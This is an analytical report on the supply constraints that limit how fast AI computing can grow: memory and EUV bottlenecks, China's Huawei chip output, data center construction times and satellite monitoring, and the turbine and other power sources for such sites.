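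Better memory has hidden some of the scarcity. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped (the speed at which they can move data in and out of memory) has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. Micron estimates that the HBM market only about doubled in value, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. The gap probably arises because each new generation of HBM is faster. But an actor can't count on faster memory to replace new factories, because the amount of memory that fits on a wafer has barely increased in a decade.

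Suppliers give different dates for the end of the shortages. In April 2026 Wei said the supply of advanced wafers would not meet demand until 2027. The head of the Korean company SK Hynix, one of the three large memory makers, said the memory shortage could last until 2030. Some memory makers went bankrupt after past booms, so the others may remain slow to build even when they have plenty of orders. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

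Chip designers can also use less memory, or slower memory. Nvidia first planned a terabyte of memory for each of its upcoming Rubin Ultra chips and has reportedly considered as little as 192 gigabytes, although it buys more HBM than anyone else. It also sells the RTX Pro 6000, which uses graphics memory instead of HBM. An actor with plenty of wafers could avoid the HBM shortage by making more chips like this, but these chips would still require DRAM.

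How well this works depends on the task. When a language model reads its input, it does a lot of calculation for each piece of data it fetches, so slow memory matters less. When it writes, it has to fetch its parameters repeatedly, so slow memory slows it down. Surveillance is mostly reading, so a regime that wanted to scan messages and flag a few of them could probably make good use of chips without HBM. A regime that wanted AI systems to replace its civil servants would need faster memory.

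### Adding tools and buying EUV machines

A chipmaker with space in an existing cleanroom can skip most of the construction. TSMC expects to start volume production at its second Arizona fab only 9 to 12 months after moving in the tools. But cleanroom space is hard to find, and CNAS names the years needed to build it as a main reason processor and memory production can't respond quickly to a surge in demand. Companies that invested little in 2023 and 2024 have few unfinished buildings to fill in 2026.

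The chipmaker also needs tools, including EUV machines from ASML for the most advanced chips. ASML makes only a few dozen of these machines a year. If the two-year wait for tools that the county commissioner in Ohio described also applies to EUV machines, one ordered in late 2026 would arrive in late 2028.

Because ASML is the only supplier, its output limits how much chipmakers can expand in total. TSMC, Intel, Samsung and the other memory makers all buy from it, so a machine that goes to Arizona isn't available for a fab in Tainan or Korea. ASML can raise its output, but it also depends on sole suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss, which makes the mirrors.

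ASML's output of EUV machines limits growth in AI chip production mainly after an actor has redirected existing production lines to AI chips. Suppose, in round numbers, that 300 EUV machines are in use and ASML delivers 50 a year. A government that somehow obtained a whole year's output would add only a sixth to the world's EUV capacity, and would then have to install the machines. It could gain far more by taking over machines that now print phone chips.

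### China without EUV machines

China has to make chips without EUV machines, because ASML does not ship them there. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to produce its own machines until after 2030.

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older deep-ultraviolet machines instead and prints the finest layers in several passes. The extra passes take up machine time and create more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. According to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, CNAS put the yield of SMIC's 7nm process at 26 percent in September 2026, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

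Huawei, which designs China's most widely used AI chips, appears to have adapted to this. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, joined two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, but the new Ascend 950 joins two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. In one example, it assumes that 70 percent of small phone dies work. Under that assumption, the textbook model of yield implies that 18 percent of the larger Ascend dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the smaller ones. The smaller dies would therefore about double Huawei's yield, but each chip contains less silicon to compute with.

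Even so, China seems to have enough wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC could make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. It thought Huawei needed at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend dies. Memory is much scarcer, as it was in the rest of the world in 2025.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The last column of the table is a rough conversion to H100 equivalents, with each Ascend 950 counted as half an H100 and each 910C as three-quarters.

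| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 320,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. The split is uncertain, and the smuggling figure is close to a guess because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

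Much of China's AI chip production relies on foreign HBM and can't continue once the stockpile runs out, which Epoch AI expects to happen in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before American export controls took effect. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is forecast to expand from about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make just 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

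The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, had earlier reached a similar conclusion. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, and estimated that this would give Huawei only 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. CFR called these assumptions very aggressive, since 800,000 was twice the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make that many. The critics underestimated how many chips China could make without EUV, although they were right that Nvidia would stay far ahead.

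Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, aimed to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Like Huawei, it depends on SMIC's yields and scarce HBM.

A government that wants to dominate its own population doesn't need to outproduce Nvidia. By the table's rough conversion, the Ascend chips with Chinese memory, whether or not it is HBM, add up to about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, five times the computing power that trained Grok 4. Most of these chips are the 950PR, which Huawei designed for processing a model's input. An actor cut off from EUV machines still has AI chips, though fewer and weaker ones.

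These chips are in use at Horinger, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's November report on the site, as summarized in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, puts its computing power at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

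Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI estimated the site's electricity use from satellite images. Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units, calculated how much heat they could remove, and based its estimate on that. The estimate for the four buildings with dense cooling, one of which was not yet running, was 286 megawatts. That fits reasonably well with the site's 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators.

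The chips inside are harder to identify. Epoch AI inferred from Huawei's sales that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older Ascends, so it isn't an independent check on the production estimates. Horinger is also weak evidence of what China can build alone, because engineers who took a 910C apart found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Horinger's next large building will be a better test. Epoch AI expects it to open in February 2028 with Ascend 950 chips.

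Xataka concludes that chips, rather than electricity, limit China's AI computing. Equipment reportedly fills only about 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding development zone, as one would expect if buildings were easier to get than chips, though one site can't prove Xataka's conclusion. Weaker chips also use more power for the same computing. Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as those in Chinese data centers, which would therefore get only about 40 percent as much computing from the same electricity.

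The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is planning another large site in Inner Mongolia, with at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips to run its models, according to TechNode (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and DeepSeek's schedule depends on how quickly Huawei can deliver them.

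## Building the data center

AI chips need a building with power and cooling, which takes less time to build than a fab. A typical data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to the research firm Sightline Climate, cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The fastest builders have had their first chips running within a few months.

### From bare land to running chips

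A data center is basically a warehouse, so it doesn't need a cleanroom or ground that hardly vibrates. Companies choose land mostly for its access to power, and Epoch AI considers most other factors, including distance to users, much less important. Crews clear and level the site, pour foundations, and put up a frame, walls and a roof.

Much of the remaining work goes into cooling and electricity. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips absorbs their heat and passes it to water, which carries it outdoors. There, air-cooled chillers blow the heat away with fans, or cooling towers remove it by evaporating some of the water. A substation lowers the voltage of grid power, and other equipment distributes the power to the racks. Diesel generators usually provide backup power.

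Technicians then bring in the racks and connect each one to power, coolant and the network that lets thousands of chips work on one model. Finally they test everything together, a step called commissioning. They run the chips at full load, look for leaks and faulty connections, and check that the backup power takes over if the main supply fails.

Many of these steps overlap. Factories can make the chillers, transformers and racks while crews are still pouring foundations. On a large campus, crews also work on several buildings at once. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe is building, will have eight buildings. On September 26, 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Building 1 was running, crews were finishing Building 2, Building 3 had some of its chillers, and Building 4 had a roof. The main substation wasn't ready, but an older one could supply the first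 two buildings.

Owners open such a campus one building at a time so that finished buildings don't stand idle. An Abilene building costs about $3.9 billion with its chips, which lose value as better ones appear. Power and chips also tend to arrive in stages, and crews can move from one building to the next. In an extreme case, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, already had 910 megawatts (MW) of power for computing when the land for Buildings 19 to 32 was still bare, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. An actor who builds a campus therefore has useful capacity long before it is complete.

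### How long it takes to reach a gigawatt

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date three milestones for each large site: when land clearing or construction starts, when the site first operates, and when the whole facility can draw 1 GW. That 1 GW includes cooling and other overheads. By default, Epoch AI assumes that these add 20 percent to the power used for computing at big cloud companies' sites and 40 percent elsewhere.

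It is hard to tell from overhead images when a building starts operating. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that this happens 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. It used this assumption to date the opening of New Carlisle's first seven buildings to June 2025, when their roofs had been complete for over five months, so that date isn't evidence for the assumption. Abilene's Building 4 seems to have taken longer, about eight months. It had a roof by late September 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it began operating in May 2026.

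Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) projected that data centers would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. No site had reached 1 GW yet, so every figure in the range was a projection. The shortest, 12 months, was xAI's own plan for Colossus 2, its second Memphis site.

Two sites have since passed 1 GW. The dates in the table come from the pages on Abilene and New Carlisle and from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *Meta Hyperion*. The 1 GW dates are rough, because they come from adding the usual overheads to Epoch AI's estimates of how much power the computers use.

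| Site | Land clearing | First operation | 1 GW for the whole facility | Start to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2025 | October 2025 | By June 2026 | At most 15–16 months |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | February 2024 | June 2025 | By March 2026 | About 25 months |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | May 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 (estimate) | About 29 months |
| Hyperion (Meta) | December 2024 | January 2028 (projection) | January 2028 (projection) | About 36 months |

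The observed range is therefore about 15 to 25 months. This is somewhat too optimistic for large projects overall, because the slower ones haven't reached 1 GW yet. In its first edition, Epoch AI expected five sites to reach 1 GW between January and July 2026. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle reached it one to four months late. Abilene was still below it in September. According to Epoch AI's late-November figures, Meta's Prometheus had 676 MW for computing and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta had 636 MW, so both were probably still below 1 GW.

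The measured build time also depends on when the count starts. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that seven buildings at New Carlisle were running within seven months of the start of construction in September 2024. Epoch AI's dates give 16 months for the same buildings, mostly because Epoch counts from when crews began clearing the land.

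A broader study suggests that builders are getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) tracked 138 American projects due in 2025 by satellite each week, and found that the median build had become five months shorter. Large campuses took no longer than smaller sites, which SynMax attributes partly to standard designs and prefabricated modules. SynMax sells this kind of data, and its summary doesn't give the median build time. The study covers only projects that broke ground. Developers had announced nearly 600 projects for 2026, and SynMax expected only about 200 to open.

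### Colossus in 122 days

The fastest well-known case is xAI's first Colossus data center, in Memphis. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, work started on April 24, 2024, and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips were running by September 2, 131 days later. The build has also been reported as taking 122 days, a difference small enough to come from using different milestones for the start or finish.

xAI didn't start from bare land. It moved into a disused Electrolux appliance factory, so it already had a floor, walls and a roof. It must also have arranged its chip supply early. If the 16 weeks that Epoch AI allows from processor to finished chip held in 2024, TSMC had already made the processors for the first 25,000 chips when work on the site began, since those chips were running by August 11.

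Much of the supporting equipment was temporary. xAI powered the site with gas turbines as well as the local grid, and cooled it with chillers. A second substation was almost connected in March 2025, and a third was connected by February 2026. While xAI replaced the chillers with cooling towers in the fall of 2025, the site's estimated power for computing fell temporarily from 340 MW to 268 MW.

The 122 days also leave out the time xAI spent finding the building and securing chips, and they cover only 139 MW of power for computing, about a seventh of what Colossus 2 had in June 2026. The first site did not reach 340 MW until July 2025, 15 months after the start. Even so, 100,000 H100s were enough to train a leading model. An actor who wants a modest amount of computing power quickly could probably repeat this, given a suitable building and chips ready to ship.

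Meta has shown that chips can be installed before a data center's permanent buildings are finished. In 2025 it began putting them in climate-controlled fabric structures, which the industry calls tents. At one site, SynMax dates the land clearing to April 27 and the first structures to June 22, eight weeks later. This was the fastest project in SynMax's data, but SynMax treats it as an outlier with higher operating risk. Overall, Meta's 11 projects took longer than the industry average.

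### Abilene and Hyperion

Abilene is a better example of a large new campus. Building 1 took 16 months from land clearing to operation. Oracle, which owns the chips, started delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks three months were enough to install and start some 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Building 2 followed in December 2025, and Buildings 3 and 4 around May 2026. By September 10, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1, based on how long Building 3 took, but has no confirmation from Oracle.

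Even this site had a head start, because its older substation dated from 2022. A builder without an existing substation would have needed another source of power for the first two buildings.

Hyperion, in Louisiana, looks much slower. Crews began clearing land in December 2024 and were working on the foundations in October 2025. By April 2026, the first two buildings had roofs and most of their cooling. Under the 150-day rule, these buildings could have opened in September, but Meta's date for the first phase is 2028. Epoch AI assumes that this phase will have about 1,630 MW for computing and that Meta's date matches the completion of three gas turbines. The roofs and cooling suggest that Meta could finish the buildings sooner, so 36 months is a poor estimate of how long construction has to take.

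The final size is also uncertain. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* announces 5 GW for computing. Epoch AI sees no concrete evidence that this site alone will reach 5 GW, but Fortune (2026) found that Meta had bought about 1,400 more acres next door, where work had begun. By Epoch AI's usual cost figures, 5 GW would need about $60 billion for construction and $130 billion for computers, so the announced $50 billion would cover most of the construction but few of the computers.

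### Seeing a site before it runs

The same satellite images can warn outsiders that an AI data center is being built. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a substation as features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Cleared land is visible even earlier. When Epoch AI knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched images of the county for fresh clearings and recognized Amazon's usual buildings.

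Free satellite images are blurry but arrive about every three days, so a campus on open land is hard to miss. The land clearing for Hyperion was visible three years before its planned opening. The fastest builds give the least warning. At Colossus 1, the first visible sign was a new road beside an old factory, and the chips were running about four months later.

Images are less reliable for showing whether a building is operating. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four Abilene buildings were operating. Five days later, Oracle said that 200 MW were operational, equivalent to only two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its date for the other two to May.

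Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images from SynMax suggested about 40 percent of American AI data center projects were behind schedule, which the companies denied. One example was the Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, where crews were working on only one building in April 2026. Tom's Hardware compared this with a late 2026 delivery date for the whole project. According to Epoch AI, only the first building was due then, and the full campus would take until late 2028. At least part of the apparent delay comes from confusing these two dates.

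Some sites go unnoticed. In November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 percent. Sites below 100 MW are easier to miss, as are those built to Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside.

Satellite images also rarely show who uses a site. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to take over all the computing power at Colossus 1. An image from mid-June shows no major change since February apart from some solar panels. If a faction seized a running data center, images might show just as little change.

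### Spreading the work over small sites

An actor could try to avoid detection by using many small sites. Twelve facilities of just under 100 MW each would together match Abilene. This would work well for serving (running finished models for users), because separate copies don't need to exchange data constantly. Distance would also add little delay. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a long answer.

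Training is harder to spread out because the chips have to keep sharing their results. Bye's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* reported that large training runs still had to happen mostly within a small area, and that buildings could work together over roughly 20 miles. Microsoft has since linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they can train the same model, according to the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. But these are two very large sites with a dedicated network, so they don't show that dozens of small ones could do the same.

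Surveillance and automated administration both depend on running trained models, which can be spread across small sites, so satellites give the weakest warning about the uses that matter most for control. But small sites don't seem to be much quicker to build. At Lake Mariner in New York State, where Anthropic is the likely user, the first 42 MW building took almost a year from land clearing to operation, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner*. Building a dozen of these would also require a dozen sets of permits and power supplies, and any of the sites could attract attention.

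### What money can shorten

Spending more can shorten most of the work on the building itself. A builder can buy an empty factory, put up tents, order prefabricated modules or hire larger crews. Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. More money also helps builders install racks faster. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 went from 25,000 to 100,000 running chips in 22 days. Rented chillers can temporarily replace permanent cooling.

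Commissioning is harder to shorten. Technicians can test several halls at once, but they can't run racks at full load until the power and cooling systems work, and they have to fix each fault before repeating the test. None of the published schedules lists this step separately, so nobody outside the companies knows how short it could be.

Spending more money late in a project does little to speed up delivery of equipment that takes a long time to make. In February 2026, developers planned to open 16 GW of American data centers that year, and Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the projects to open late or never. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment as the causes. Sightline found that developers who signed contracts for power and equipment early were opening sites quickly, according to Axios.

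With chips, electrical equipment and power available, a determined builder could probably have its first cluster running in four to eight months and reach a gigawatt in about 15. The four-month figure comes from Colossus 1 and the other two from Colossus 2, which also began beside an existing building and used gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Without power, the builder can finish the halls just as quickly but can't run the chips in them.

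## Getting electricity: new power plants and on-site power

AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. New York State uses about that much at its peak. Nearly all of this power came from the existing grid. Around that time, SemiAnalysis wrote that every major AI cluster except Musk's ran on grid power. Builders who can't get enough power from the grid need new power plants, and most American builders choose natural gas because it can supply power day and night.

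### From a reservation to a running gas plant

The standard large gas plant is a combined-cycle plant. It burns gas in a turbine, then uses the hot exhaust to make steam that drives a second turbine. The largest gas turbines produce roughly 400 MW each. Adding the steam turbine makes the plant more efficient, but it requires a boiler, a cooling system and a lot of high-pressure pipe.

A buyer first pays a manufacturer to reserve a production slot for a gas turbine. At Siemens Energy, one of the three big makers, reservations become firm orders after 6 to 12 months on average, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). Meanwhile, the buyer arranges land, permits and fuel. Arranging the fuel supply can take as long as building a data center. In Louisiana, a pipeline company allows 19 months from its federal application to the opening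 of a 13-mile branch line that will supply the plants powering Meta's Hyperion campus (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

Crews can pour the foundations before the turbine arrives. Then boilermakers assemble the boiler, welders join pipes that must pass X-ray inspection, and millwrights align the turbine to within thousandths of an inch. The work doesn't take a huge number of people. The 1,875 MW Guernsey plant in Ohio had close to 1,000 construction workers at its peak, a third of the number at the Abilene data center. But workers in some of these trades are scarce, and the United States has only 10,200 boilermakers.

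During commissioning, crews fire the turbine, blow steam through the new pipes to clear debris, connect the generator and run the plant at full load. If the designers planned for it, the gas turbines can start producing power before the steam half is finished.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) gives 36 to 48 months from ordering a combined-cycle plant to operating it. Buyers now wait longer than that for a large turbine alone, so the figure must describe a market with shorter queues. The average wait for a turbine was about two years in 2021, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). Subtracting this leaves 12 to 24 months between the turbine's delivery and a working plant.

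In March 2026, Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), said that large turbines take more than five years from order to delivery. Because construction continues after the turbine arrives, an ordinary buyer who orders a large combined-cycle plant today could easily wait six or seven years for its power.

### The order books

| Maker | Orders in mid-2026 | Wait | Recent output |
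|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW, including reservations | Deliveries in 2031 | 3 GW in one quarter |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of firm orders | About three years | 15–16 GW expected in the year |
| Mitsubishi | 32–35 GW | Deliveries in 2031–34 | Aims to double its 2024 capacity |

GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors in July that the company was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). Most of the other numbers come from *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026), which gives two figures for Mitsubishi. Mitsubishi's delivery dates come from an interview with the company's regional head, Javier Cavada, in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

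The first two rows aren't directly comparable because GE Vernova's figure includes reservations and Siemens Energy's 69 GW doesn't. Siemens Energy expected to have 90 to 100 GW including reservations by the end of its fiscal year in September, so the gap between the two companies is smaller than it looks.

GE Vernova's queue grew from 62 GW under contract at the end of September 2025 to 83 GW in its next quarterly results. *GE Vernova Aktie* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, reports that the queue had reached 122 GW by September 2026 and that the company was selling slots for 2032. Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards* reports that Strazik expects at least 150 GW by the end of 2027, about 90 GW of it in firm orders.

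Estimates of industry-wide gas turbine orders in 2025 range from 100 GW (EPRI) to 110 GW (Wood Mackenzie). Factories can make only 60 to 70 GW a year, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. If Wood Mackenzie's figures are right, a year like 2025 adds about 45 GW to the backlog, or eight months of global production.

### Why the makers expand slowly

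Turbine makers expanded during the dot-com boom, when people also expected computers to need far more electricity, and lost money when the collapse left them with factories they couldn't use. Noble thinks today's demand is safer because it comes from many kinds of customers. Data centers account for only about a fifth of GE Vernova's contracted capacity.

Even so, buyers can change their plans after placing large orders. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, ordered equipment from GE Vernova to supply just under 8 GW to one site in Ohio. In November 2026, SoftBank recorded a $3.7 billion charge after revising its purchasing plans for data center projects, including the Ohio site. GE Vernova had protected itself by collecting more than half of the contract's cash value before delivering anything.

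Turbine makers are similarly careful about new factories. GE Vernova plans to expand from 20 GW a year to 30 GW in 2030, but an analyst quoted by Jaffe said this depends on firm orders for later years. Mitsubishi's finance chief said doubling its capacity didn't mean it was immediately seeking twice as many orders.

The shortage is also profitable for manufacturers. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be nearly 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*. Siemens Energy more than doubled its annual profit to 4.1 billion euros, according to *4,1 Milliarden Euro* by the German news agency dpa. A manufacturer still earns a lot if it expands too little, but may have to close factories if it expands too much.

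As with chip fabs, a government could remove that risk by guaranteeing to buy the output, but shortages of castings, factory space and skilled workers would remain. Noble considers these the main constraint. The blades operate in extremely hot gas, so they need special alloys, fine internal cooling channels and a heat-resistant coating. Few suppliers can make them, and Noble warns that bringing in new suppliers too quickly could shorten the life of the parts, though a regime in a hurry might accept that.

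Turbine makers can expand somewhat within a year or two. Since 2025 Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 more medium-sized turbines, and it plans another 15. High prices also attract other suppliers, such as Italy's Ansaldo Energia, which has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Wood Mackenzie expected waits to start falling by 2027, though GE Vernova's sale of 2032 slots suggests they hadn't started to by late 2026.

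### How much of the wait is a queue

Cavada says lead times for large turbines were two years just after the pandemic and are now five years or more. The machines haven't become that much harder to make, so about three of the five years must be queue time. Even the two-year figure probably includes some queuing, since the factories had other customers then too. The upper bound on process time is therefore two years for a large turbine and three to four years for the whole plant.

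Buyers can already pay to skip the queue for turbines. Some companies ordered turbines without having a site for them and now resell their places. Holbrook and colleagues describe one place that sold for 16 percent above its original fixed price, or 46 percent including all the added costs. A buyer who pays that premium gets delivery within a couple of years rather than five.

A government could take the slots held by other customers, which include utilities in many countries and account for about four-fifths of GE Vernova's contracted capacity. If the US government redirected all of GE Vernova's shipments to American data centers, it would gain about 12 GW a year at the recent rate, enough for a dozen gigawatt-scale sites. A turbine about to leave the factory could be generating electricity 12 to 24 months later, or sooner if the plant were built without its steam half. The utilities that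 lost their turbines would have to keep old plants running or risk blackouts.

### Faster and slower alternatives

| Source | Size | Time from order or decision to power | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and aircraft-derived turbines | Up to about 115 MW each | 18–36 months new, a few months rented | Less efficient, and many slots have gone |
| Piston engines | 0.5–20 MW each | Under two years (Denton, Texas) | A large site needs hundreds |
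| Fuel cells | Projects of 70–900 MW | No completed gigawatt-scale project | Nearly all orders go to one supplier |
| Solar with batteries | 5 GW of panels for a steady 1 GW | About three years (Edwards Sanborn, California) | Needs a lot of land and storage |
| Restarted reactor | About 1 GW | Five years (Browns Ferry 1, Alabama) | Very few candidates |
| New reactor | 1.1 GW each | 15–16 years (Vogtle 3 and 4, Georgia) | Cost and delay |
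| Delayed plant closure | 1.4 GW (Campbell, Michigan) | None | Adds no new capacity |

Aircraft-derived turbines are jet engines adapted to drive generators. They arrive nearly complete and can reach full power in 5 to 8 minutes. xAI used small turbines on trailers to power Colossus 2. An affiliate bought the site for the power plant in July 2025, and the data center was running by October. Mississippi had let the turbines start before they had an air permit. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant there with 41 turbines.

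Few buyers can repeat this with new machines. Noble gives 18 to 36 months for smaller turbines in general, but Holbrook and colleagues report that turbine makers' first open slots are now past 2030. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless some makers can still deliver some sizes sooner. Either way, the fastest route is to rent or buy machines that someone else already owns.

Piston engines work like truck or ship engines and run on gas. Denton's city utility ordered twelve large ones, totaling 225 MW, in late 2016, and they were running by mid-2018. Data centers now use many more. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County will have over five hundred engines of 4.25 MW each. Together they will supply more than 2.1 GW for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. The extra capacity powers cooling and lets technicians stop some engines for maintenance. Engines don't need boilermakers, but they do need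 electricians, who are also in demand inside the data center.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it, so they cause much less air pollution. They also don't need boilermakers. SemiAnalysis counts 3.8 GW of data center orders for Bloom Energy and 0.03 GW for its only listed competitor. Nobody has run a gigawatt-scale data center on fuel cells, so how quickly they can be installed at that scale is unproven.

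Solar panels with batteries don't depend on the gas supply, and there is no shortage of panels. Epoch AI cites a proposal for large off-grid solar sites that gives "around 2 years" as the time to operation, but this is the best case. The proposal allows one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction, for a total of two to four years.

Running a one-gigawatt data center steadily on solar would also take about 150 square kilometers of land, two and a half times the area of Manhattan. This uses Epoch AI's assumptions that a data center needs solar capacity of five times its load and that each gigawatt of panels takes up 30 square kilometers. Edwards Sanborn, a solar and battery plant with 875 MW of panels, took about three years to build and opened fully in 2024. A gigawatt data center would need nearly six plants of that size.

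Nuclear power is much slower. In 2008 the owners of the Vogtle plant applied for a license to build two new reactors, and they received it in 2012. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024. Together they cost more than $30 billion for 2.2 GW, or about $14,000 per kilowatt. American companies had almost no recent experience building reactors, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt partway through. Chinese builders typically finish construction in about five to seven years, so Vogtle's delay was largely avoidable.

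Restarting a closed reactor avoids most of the construction but still requires inspections and repairs. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, decided in 2002 to restart Browns Ferry 1, which had been idle since 1985. The reactor ran again in 2007. Only a few closed American reactors are still intact enough to restart.

Keeping an old plant open takes no construction. The Campbell coal plant was eight days from closing in May 2025 when a federal order kept it running. This helps a government that wants to avoid losing electricity supply, but an actor who needs more electricity for AI would still have to take Campbell's output from its current customers.

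### One gigawatt in two ways

Suppose a developer needs 1 GW for a whole data center, including cooling, and decides in December 2026.

The first option is a combined-cycle plant of about 1.2 GW, with two large gas turbines and a steam turbine. EPRI found that average prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. At $3,000, the plant would cost $3.6 billion. EPRI's prices probably cover much more of the plant than the turbines, though Noble calls them turbine prices, because Wood Mackenzie expects a turbine to cost only $600 per kilowatt in 2027. The plant could be running in four to five years if Siemens Energy supplies the turbines after a three-year wait, but it would take six to eight years with one of GE Vernova's 2032 slots.

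The second option is a mix of faster sources:

| Source | Capacity | Time to power | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented turbines | 300 MW | 3–6 months | $0.9 billion |
| Piston engines | 600 MW | 18–24 months | $1.8 billion |
| Small turbines from resold slots | 400 MW | 24–30 months | $1.75 billion |
| Total | 1,300 MW | About two and a half years | About $4.5 billion |

The sizes and times are assumptions based on the projects above. The costs are based on the same $3,000 per kilowatt, plus 46 percent for the resold slots, and include the rented turbines as if the developer bought them. Holbrook and colleagues give about $5 billion for an off-grid plant that supports 1 GW of computing equipment. A data center that draws 1 GW in total has about 0.7 GW of computing equipment, so their figure would imply $3.6 billion for its power plant. The mix may therefore cost less than the table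 suggests.

The faster option costs roughly $0.9 billion more and saves 1.5 to 5.5 years. Based on the cost figures Epoch AI uses for Hyperion, the computers in this data center would cost nearly $19 billion, so the extra expense is about 5 percent of their price. Fuel costs also rise, because a generator that is 30 percent less efficient burns 43 percent more gas to produce the same electricity.

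The mixed plant handles machine failures better than the combined-cycle plant. Several of its engines could fail without slowing any chips. If one of the combined-cycle plant's two large turbines stops, the plant loses about half its output, so it needs a grid connection or a third turbine for backup.

### Whether power slows American AI

Epoch AI's newsletter argues that people exaggerate America's power problem. Electricity supply was flat for decades, it says, largely because demand was too. AI companies can now afford expensive power because the chips in a leading data center cost about ten times as much as the electricity. Epoch AI therefore expects power to add months, but not years, to construction.

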